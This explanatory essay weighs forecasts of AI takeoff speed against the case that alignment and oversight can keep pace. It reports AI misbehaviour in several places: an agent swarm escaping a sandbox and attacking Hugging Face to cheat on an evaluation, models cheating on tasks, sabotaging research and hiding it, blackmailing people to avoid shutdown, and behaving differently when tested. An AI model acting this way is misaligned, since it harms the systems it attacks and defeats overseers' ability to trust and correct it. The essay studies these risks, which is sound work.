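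Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, which is compatible with the LEAP experts' 0.3% and 2%. Nobody can score forecasts of the largest disasters in time for the result to be useful, but people can check forecasts of smaller ones much sooner. If accidents that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion start happening well before the mid-2030s, that will be good reason to think the panel has also underestimated the risk of catastrophe.

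## The case that the world will change slowly enough to adapt

Some people argue for calm because forecasters have misjudged what AI can do more often than how quickly it changes ordinary life. If AI matches human experts in 2028 but hospitals, factories and armies take thirty years to reorganise around it, people will have time to notice what goes wrong and fix it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects superintelligence within a few years and has argued that people will experience its arrival as a series of steps small enough to get used to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who distrust estimates of existential risk, expect the transformation itself to take decades.

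### Two timelines in one forecast

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra says she suspects that many people are calm about an early AGI because they expect slow change afterwards. She argues that the dispute about danger is still mostly a dispute about dates, which is easy to miss because both sides now expect something called AGI soon. She has no survey to support this, but it fits the study of eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts, who disagreed far more about when AI would become the main force in the world than about whether powerful AI was coming.

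Cotra proposes measuring how much AI speeds up science against the average pace of discovery over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old pace, will the fields make in each calendar year after that?

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve itself for some months, while physical technology hardly changes, and will then produce centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. In what Cotra calls the "slow" view, AI speeds up its own development only as machines also take over the physical work of producing chips, power and robots. This change would be more gradual, and people would see it coming, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff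 at all. They think automated science would speed up research modestly, or only offset a slowdown that was coming anyway.

The danger from AI depends heavily on how much it speeds up progress in other fields. To use invented numbers, suppose one country leads its rival in AI by six months. If AI lets fields make 1.2 years of progress per calendar year, measured at the pace before AI, the leader's weapons are about seven months ahead. If fields make 100 years of progress per calendar year, its weapons are fifty years ahead, and it can probably impose its will on everyone else. Similarly, misaligned AI that could quickly invent a new plague and the machines it needs to survive without people would be far more dangerous than AI that has to wait for ordinary laboratories and factories.

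"Slow takeoff" can mean a world transformed within five years of AGI or one that has barely changed by 2050. The starting point is also ambiguous, because people use "AGI" for different systems. Cotra writes that people who expect AGI in a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder kind of system, which makes their takeoff look longer than it is. Two forecasters might both expect superintelligence in 2036. If one uses "AGI" for a system that handles most office tasks under supervision, and expects it in 2027, that forecaster will report a nine-year takeoff. If the other uses it for a system that can replace a leading scientist, and expects it in 2034, the reported takeoff will be two years, even though the two may agree about everything that will happen.

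Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but a transformed economy only by 2060 has a short timeline for AGI and a long one for transformative AI. If such people are calm, it may be because they don't expect rapid change. In that case, their calm is little evidence that anyone could manage rapid change.

### Altman's gradual transition

Altman expects rapid change, but in his early 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* he argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening. OpenAI would release each stronger model in turn and learn from how people used it. People would discover the benefits and faults of a weaker system before they encountered a stronger one, and governments would have time to write rules. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, its failures should be only somewhat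 worse than those people have already dealt with.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that takeoff had already started and felt much less strange than one would expect. He observed that people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to grow rich so fast that it could consider policies nobody could afford before. He thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

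Altman's case that people can adapt depends heavily on developers first solving alignment, and then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Gradual change is his answer to lost jobs and outdated institutions, but it helps with alignment only indirectly, by giving researchers practice on weaker systems. He also noted that even a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use a model.

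The argument's weak point is that smooth progress need not be slow. Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve. Parliaments don't pass laws faster as AI improves faster. If a new law takes three years and AI's abilities double every year, AI is 8 times as capable by the time the law takes effect. If they double every three months, it is about 4,000 times as capable, though progress is smooth in both cases. Altman also gives reasons to expect the doublings to come faster, since he imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year or a month, and robots that build more robots.

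### Would AGI come more gradually if it came sooner?

Altman's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* also claims that it may be safer for AGI to arrive soon. It divides possible futures by whether AGI comes early or late and whether takeoff is fast or slow, and reports that many people at OpenAI considered early AGI with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant".

The argument relies on the idea of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that developers could use for AI but don't yet. If everyone stopped AI research for ten years while chips kept improving, the first company to start again could immediately train a far larger model, and AI's abilities would jump. Each model can be only somewhat larger than the last if companies use chips as they become available.

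*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) makes the strongest version of this case its two authors could find, although neither fully accepts it. They list several reasons why an early takeoff might be easier to slow down. At the time, only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most of their leaders took the danger seriously. Training a leading model took so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, some of them less careful, and a breakthrough in chips might cause a sudden jump.

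On this argument, a slow takeoff is valuable because a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments tend to make rules in response to things they can see. It could therefore make sense to give up some months before takeoff to gain fewer months during it.

The authors concede that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better, since it would give as much time during takeoff and more time before it. They argue only that a slow takeoff is less likely after a long wait.

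One commenter estimated that if better algorithms and better chips contribute equally to progress, a six-month pause in AI research would shorten the more valuable takeoff period by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause. By that estimate, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter guessed that for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months before it, so the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30.

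This calculation assumes that chips keep improving during the pause. The second commenter also pointed out that chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few governments or firms could slow it for everyone. If chips stopped improving too, the pause would not reduce the time available later.

Another objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter who raised this still favoured hurrying, based on a comparison of two imagined worlds. In a world with a fast takeoff and very hard alignment, hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% with waiting. But the guessed survival chances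 determine this result almost regardless of how likely each world is, because they make hurrying better as long as the second world has more than about a 2% chance of being real.

Other readers doubted OpenAI's motives. One thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and intensified the race, which makes coordination harder. Another asked why Altman, if he was worried about an overhang, was then raising money to make more AI chips.

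The argument also depended on conditions that have since changed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that rival states can match the best models within months and that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind. The few cautious Western companies of 2023 now have close competitors. AGI now seems much closer than most people expected in 2023, but at an event in February 2026, Altman described "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and found this stressful, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. This is not what he had hoped for, but one person's impression can't refute the theory, since takeoff might have been even faster after a delay.

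### Decades between invention and effect

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate inventing better AI methods from building useful products, adopting those products, and reorganising firms and laws around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not change the world suddenly.

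AI adoption is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar process of trial and feedback, because developers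 could not let them learn by crashing.

Even in safer settings, habits and workplaces change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures describe much weaker systems than today's, but they are still good evidence that people can have access to a technology and hardly use it.

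Narayanan and Kapoor need more than slow change to conclude that AI risk is manageable. They argue that AI does good or harm when it is deployed, not when it is developed, so companies, regulators and courts have many chances to intervene between a new ability and its effects on the world. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that keeping control of AI isn't particularly hard and doesn't require solving alignment, whereas Altman's argument depends on solving it.

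They stress that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader may accept one and reject the other. Cotra's diagnosis therefore only partly fits them. Even if they became convinced that AI would transform the economy within five years, they could still believe that people would control it.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, and rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Programs that can find software flaws far faster than people can have been available as free downloads for years. They mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems under test. To guard against biological weapons,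 Kapoor and Narayanan recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

Slow adoption may even make misuse worse. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital needs years to change its software. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended systems that AI will put at risk, and admit that the American government has done little to strengthen them. Their plan would make the risk low if governments carried it out in time, but their own theory that institutions usually change slowly gives little reason to expect that.

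In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes both halves of the case: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes some of the same points with another year's evidence. Much of the dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. Alexander thinks it could lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better software can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems.

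An incident in July 2026 counts against the claim that AI does harm only once it is deployed. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. No customer was using it for that work, and no regulator or court had a chance to step in. But the incident also mildly supports the idea that people can regain control, because OpenAI was able to shut the agent down. Brian Jackson, a research director quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), points out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and could not sustain themselves.

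AI companies also face the fewest barriers to adopting AI. They know the systems, write their own rules and can use a model before anyone else has seen it. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research inside one company, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, makes no difference to that danger.

### Twenty years to automate office work

Ege Erdil gave a more quantitative case for slow change in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. His median estimate was that full automation of remote work, meaning any job a person can do from home, was about 20 years away. He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

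Erdil estimated that AI would have to earn about $20 trillion a year to match the world's wages for jobs that people can do from home. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and these jobs account for 46% of their wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled that figure up to the whole world, where a smaller share of jobs can be done from home. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

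Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, doubled at most twice more in the next 25 years. The date depends on the exact percentage, but any noticeable slowdown puts it more than ten years away.

A second calculation, based on computing power, gave a similar date. Erdil guessed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaced. AI tends to have a huge advantage on tasks that people do badly and a smaller one on tasks that evolution prepared people for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but the research agents of early 2025 were less than ten times faster than people. If a human brain performs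 about 10^15 operations a second, all human brains together perform nearly 10^25. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024. With cheaper chips and spending of $10 trillion a year, the total would reach about 10^26 in 20 years.

He doubted that AI could shorten this by rewriting its own software. Researchers do more than write code, and their experiments need chips and data that extra thinking can't replace. He gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in computing power. He also admitted that his arguments against such an acceleration were not very strong, and that if they failed, it was about as likely as not.

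Erdil's essay is about timing and doesn't claim that the risk is manageable. A reader could use the earlier model to argue that more time would make it so, since in that model twenty years of safety work instead of five cuts the chance of unready safeguards from 61% to 14%. Erdil also expects AI to take over much of the economy before progress speeds up sharply, which would give people warning.

After that, he expects explosive growth. Most of the time to adapt comes before AI is very powerful, and according to the argument for an early AGI, that time is the least useful. If safety researchers can learn little until they have dangerous systems to study, fifteen extra years are worth much less than the model suggests. Altman and Erdil can't both be right about this, so anyone reassured by both has to choose between them.

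### Evidence on the speed of takeoff

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters whether AI research would speed itself up, and what would follow. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018.

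| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Evidence that AI could do long research projects would bring the two groups close together on whether progress would accelerate, but not on the consequences. When they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts of extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of the Covid pandemic. A wide gap between their forecasts remained.

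Cotra describes the same disagreement. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and thought physical obstacles and human intervention would hold back the effects anyway. Eighteen people are far too few to settle who is right, and on several questions participants differed by factors of a hundred or more. But the survey shows that a person can accept very fast AI progress and still expect the world to stay ordinary.

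Economic data so far fit slow diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their 2026 essay, accepts their view of the labour market because American economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. He still worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Altman now holds a similar view of the economy, and said in an August 2026 interview, reported in Ámbito's *Sam Altman admitió un error grave con la inteligencia artificial*, that he had been wrong to expect GPT-4 to upend the software business quickly. Companies keep buying from the same suppliers and workers keep using the same tools. Altman thought a slower transition might give them more time to adapt.

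Steady economic figures are weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than they seem. On the fast view, AI improves itself inside data centres for months while physical technology hardly changes, so the figures would look much the same shortly before a fast takeoff as they would if none were coming. They are stronger evidence against Cotra's "slow" takeoff in the next year or two, because on that view factories and energy use would change visibly before AI could fully automate science.

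Evidence from inside AI companies is more telling. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. This suggests a real acceleration, though less than a threefold one, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Altman said in February that OpenAI's internal systems were already speeding up its own research. Neither company has shown that the acceleration will reinforce itself. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and Erdil expects shortages of chips and data to get in the way first.

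### How the forecasts have changed in 2026

According to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February that gradual release had been "working surprisingly well so far". He also said that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. In July, around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, he said that the singularity had arrived and would be hugely positive.

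NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were asking for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Altman would relax the limits as safety measures are shown to work and human abilities grow. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman told an interviewer it would be very bad if the world and AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

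This is a bigger change than a revised date. In 2025 Altman predicted that people would keep up with AI, and wanted superintelligence to be as widely available as possible once developers had solved alignment. He and Brockman now think that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Under their proposal, AI development would have to wait for people to catch up, so companies and governments would have to make the transition gradual. OpenAI's 2023 essay already said that developers might need to slow down at critical moments. *Our principles* likewise says the company expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

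Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views much less, and their theory gives them little reason to. They wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt the theory, because it predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. Most of what happened in 2026 therefore doesn't count against it, but it is also hard to test, because one year can't disprove a prediction about decades. They have made a few more specific predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

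Narayanan and Kapoor also named recursive self-improvement as one development that would make them more likely to be wrong. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development, chiefly because he fears recursive self-improvement is near, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei could be mistaken, and faster research with human help is not the same as AI improving itself alone. Even so, someone who found their safety case convincing in 2025 should probably trust it somewhat less now, while keeping most of their confidence in the economic case.

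Erdil's forecast is easier to check. He wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years, and investors can follow that figure each quarter. His doubts about self-improving software can also be tested. He gave a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration. The estimated doubling of the pace at Anthropic is well short of that, and the company may have added chips during that time. A tenfold acceleration without many more chips would be strong evidence against him, and it could happen before the productivity figures showed anything unusual.

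## The case that safety work can keep pace with fast progress

If AI does make its own development ten times faster, people won't have decades to adapt, even if institutions such as hospitals and parliaments change slowly. Some people who expect a fast transition are still hopeful. They think AI will speed up safety research too, and that determined researchers can fix the faults in each generation of models before the same faults become catastrophic in a stronger generation.

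### Who makes the case, and on what conditions

In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He expected AI to be able to build its successor without human help on a similar schedule. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country in about 2027. He thought such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Even so, he said humanity's odds were good if people act "decisively and carefully".

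He said that to make the risk low, developers must learn to give models stable and decent characters, look inside them for hidden problems, watch how they behave in use, and publish what goes wrong. He said governments must also pass laws that bind the least careful companies. He was most worried about the laws and those companies.

Amodei's optimism also depends on his view of how training shapes models. Pessimists argue that models will come to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Amodei thinks this argument hides too many assumptions. He reports that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, that later training selects among these, and that models don't pursue one narrow goal in practice. He accepts that a model could end up with a paranoid or violent character, or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme,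 so he considers misalignment a real risk. But he doesn't think anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a narrower claim in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He gives no year for superintelligence, but he writes that an AI as good as people at alignment research is "in sight". He thinks aligning superintelligence is still an unsolved problem but increasingly looks solvable, provided that people keep doing the work and AI doesn't improve so quickly that they run out of time.

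In April 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published a plan of this kind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It treats very powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and sets out a research programme that might make the risk low but isn't guaranteed to. Developers would use AI to help judge a model's work during training, and would use monitoring and access controls in case the training failed. The plan assumes that AI won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it. As with Altman's gradual transition, smooth progress could still be fast, since AI systems could put in a year's worth of research effort within a month.

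### How each generation would help align the next

Safety work starts with today's models, which Amodei now considers a rich source of insight into what can go wrong. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares using them to study the dangers of powerful AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

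Researchers can study faults in AI models and sometimes fix them with simple changes. In one experiment Amodei describes, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it ways to do so. After cheating, the model began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to say that cheating was welcome because it would help researchers understand the tasks. The example supports the hope that people can correct models, but few people would have guessed the fix from theory. Amodei expects training to contain a vast number of such traps, some of which people may notice only when it is too late.

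The models then take over more of the safety research. Leike thinks people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it well, but don't need to align superintelligence themselves. If people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI could too, and a company could run many copies of it.

By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Leike's team, whereas a year earlier people had written most of the code by hand. It could run standard experiments mostly alone, and it did most of the work of reading transcripts, the records of what models do and say. Several versions of Claude had also passed the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. Leike expects the remaining steps to be small improvements on existing models, which would let the team adjust its safeguards as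 it goes.

### Can people check the work?

Checking research may be harder than producing it. Whether a safety argument holds is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a program passes its tests. Leike calls such tasks "fuzzy" and says his team spent a good part of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard ones, but made little progress and doesn't really know why.

His answer is to make as much of the research as possible measurable. One measure is the performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on correct answers reaches 90%. Researchers instead train the strong model only on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. If it reaches 81%, it has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points, or 70% of the gap. This imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. An automated researcher can try thousands of training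 methods and keep those that raise the percentage recovered, without anyone having to judge every idea.

The measure depends on someone knowing the right answers, and nobody will know them with a superhuman model. Leike compares the problem to improving a score on a test that "you can't look at and don't fully trust". A method that scores well on questions with known answers may not work on questions without them.

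A reader of his essay raised a different problem. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. Five reviewers who err independently will all miss it about once in 3,000 papers, while five copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it once in five. The reader added that every part of research requires judgement. A model that writes code also decides which results to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't practically check every such choice.

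Leike proposes asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This catches accidental errors but is much less effective against blind spots that all the copies share. He also points out that human researchers will be able to read and understand a human-level model's alignment work, since alignment is their own field. That is a better answer, but the plan depends on a limited period in which models are good enough to multiply research output and people can still follow what they do. A fast takeoff could make that period very short.

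Models used for safety work may try to cheat as well as make honest mistakes. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) summarises one result as Claude fixing all ten alignment failures and then trying to cheat 2.4% of the time. A model with that record would be extremely useful to a team that checks everything. But if the same rate held over 10,000 research tasks, reviewers would have to find about 240 attempts to cheat.

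### Could a flawed model pass on its flaws?

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, is a critic of this plan. He thinks current models are quite well aligned and agrees that having each model help align the next is the main hope. But he expects alignment to get substantially harder.

Hubinger's main fear is that a misaligned model will do safety research badly on purpose. Such a model could be dangerous even if it couldn't take over the world itself, because developers will probably use it to design its successor. If it could align that successor to itself, a more capable system would then pursue its aims. Hubinger also expects developers to train models very hard on long tasks in which gaining resources or influence helps them succeed. This training might favour characters that seek power, even if most of the characters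 a model absorbs from human writing are decent. He gives each of his scenarios less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, and thinks it quite plausible that things will work out.

Simulations give some support to the worry about sabotage. *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a study in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research task. The model interfered with the work without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. In one run, it altered files so that an experiment seemed to work although nobody had applied the treatment being tested. The researchers had picked scenarios likely to expose failures, and they warn that twenty runs per model are too few to rank models by safety. The study shows that a leading model can corrupt research, but it is weak evidence of how often the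 model would do so in ordinary work.

In a forum debate with Hubinger, an optimist compared alignment to a proof by induction, in which each aligned model helps align the next. The optimist argued that the new model is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so the overseer can instil good values early. The optimist also thought developers could survive many failures and learn from them, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls, because no single new model would suddenly be able to overpower everyone.

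The reliability each handover needs depends heavily on whether failures can be repaired. Suppose each handover has a 98% chance of producing an aligned successor, and nobody can repair a failure. After ten handovers, the chance that the models are still aligned is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Keeping it above 95% would require each handover to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If people usually notice a bad handover and go back to the previous model, 98% may be good enough. Hubinger's scenario is dangerous because the flawed model would influence whether people notice the failure.

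He also doubts that the steps will stay small. He argues that AI's abilities are growing exponentially, so each step from one model to the next is larger than the previous step. Another participant replied that this depends on the units. If the longest task that models can complete grows from one hour to two, four and eight, the steps are one, two and four hours, but each is also one doubling. That participant had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, and said that progress on it had been roughly linear.

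The line has since become steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace on this same index has doubled since October 2025. The participant had expected such an acceleration eventually, and thought that progress would still depend on computing power and research effort in the same way, with AI labour counted as effort. That may be true, but the people reviewing the work would still have less time to review each advance.

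None of these units measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next. The optimist suggested testing this directly by having an older Claude model oversee a newer, stronger one. Hubinger, speaking from experience, said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems and was "very much not there yet". The optimist agreed that this was a fair reason to be less confident.

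### Which kind of research speeds up more?

Even if AI can do good safety research, capability research may benefit more, and in the earlier model of safeguards, the ratio between the two is what matters. METR considers a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible at Anthropic, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data on its own models in November and found only a small increase on a similar measure, even though many of its staff use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The speed-up may differ between companies, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

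Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for safety research. The closest is an informal poll from around November 2025, which Leike mentions in a footnote, in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If three-quarters of a team with AI is worth as much as the whole team without it, AI makes each person about a third more productive. At the lower figure, the gain is 11%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gain is probably larger now, but a third is far below the sixfold increase that reduced the risk in the earlier model.

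How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work it can do. Suppose AI does its share of a project ten times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. If AI's share is 90%, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so research goes about five times as fast. If its share is 50%, the project takes 0.55 of the original time, so research goes less than twice as fast.

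Capability research has clear scores to aim at, which suggests that AI can take on a larger share of it than of safety research. Leike replies that decisions about taste, such as which ideas to pursue, take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If so, safety research is closer to the 90% case, and automated engineering would multiply its output even if people still made all the judgements. But once the engineering takes hours instead of weeks, judgement and checking will take up most of researchers' time, and they will be tempted to hand those over to AI too.

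Companies can also change the ratio by moving people and computing power to safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. That is much less comforting than Amodei's "very small", although both men believe effort makes a large difference. The technology minister who drew her line at 2% would agree with Greenblatt about what to do, but she would not call a 7% risk low.

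### What improved in 2025

Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about alignment to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. Companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on tests or lied. In simulations, most leading models also blackmailed people who planned to shut them down. Theorists had feared that such training would produce roughly this behavior.

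The models then became better behaved, and Leike's main evidence for this comes from automated auditing. An auditor AI receives a scenario, such as a request to build a shopping assistant for illegal goods, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike thinks simple measures worked, such as adding training examples of the right behaviour.

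Results on the blackmail test changed the most. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame reports that in May 2026 Anthropic described changes to its training and said that several later models had never attempted blackmail in the test. The company added that the models might have learned about the test beforehand, and that doing well on it did not guarantee safety in other situations. Even if the models had not learned about the test, no blackmail in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high for a system that companies run millions of times.

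Models may behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Amodei writes that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it treat the situation as real. Leike thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the progress. After Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, the model recognised them less often and behaved better. This is good evidence, but only for one model from one company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, remains doubtful about alignment tests in general, because it is hard to tell whether a company's training made its models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

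*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If each generation misbehaves half as often as the last but can do three times as much damage when it does, the expected damage rises by half with each generation. After five generations it is more than seven times what it was, even though every chart of how often models misbehave would show steady progress.

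### What went wrong in 2026

The worst incident so far was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Amodei describes the OpenAI agents involved as a swarm that acted like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

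Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had still behaved badly, because they disregarded signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

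Anthropic's search for these cases shows how much oversight already depends on AI. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million would need about 4,000 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

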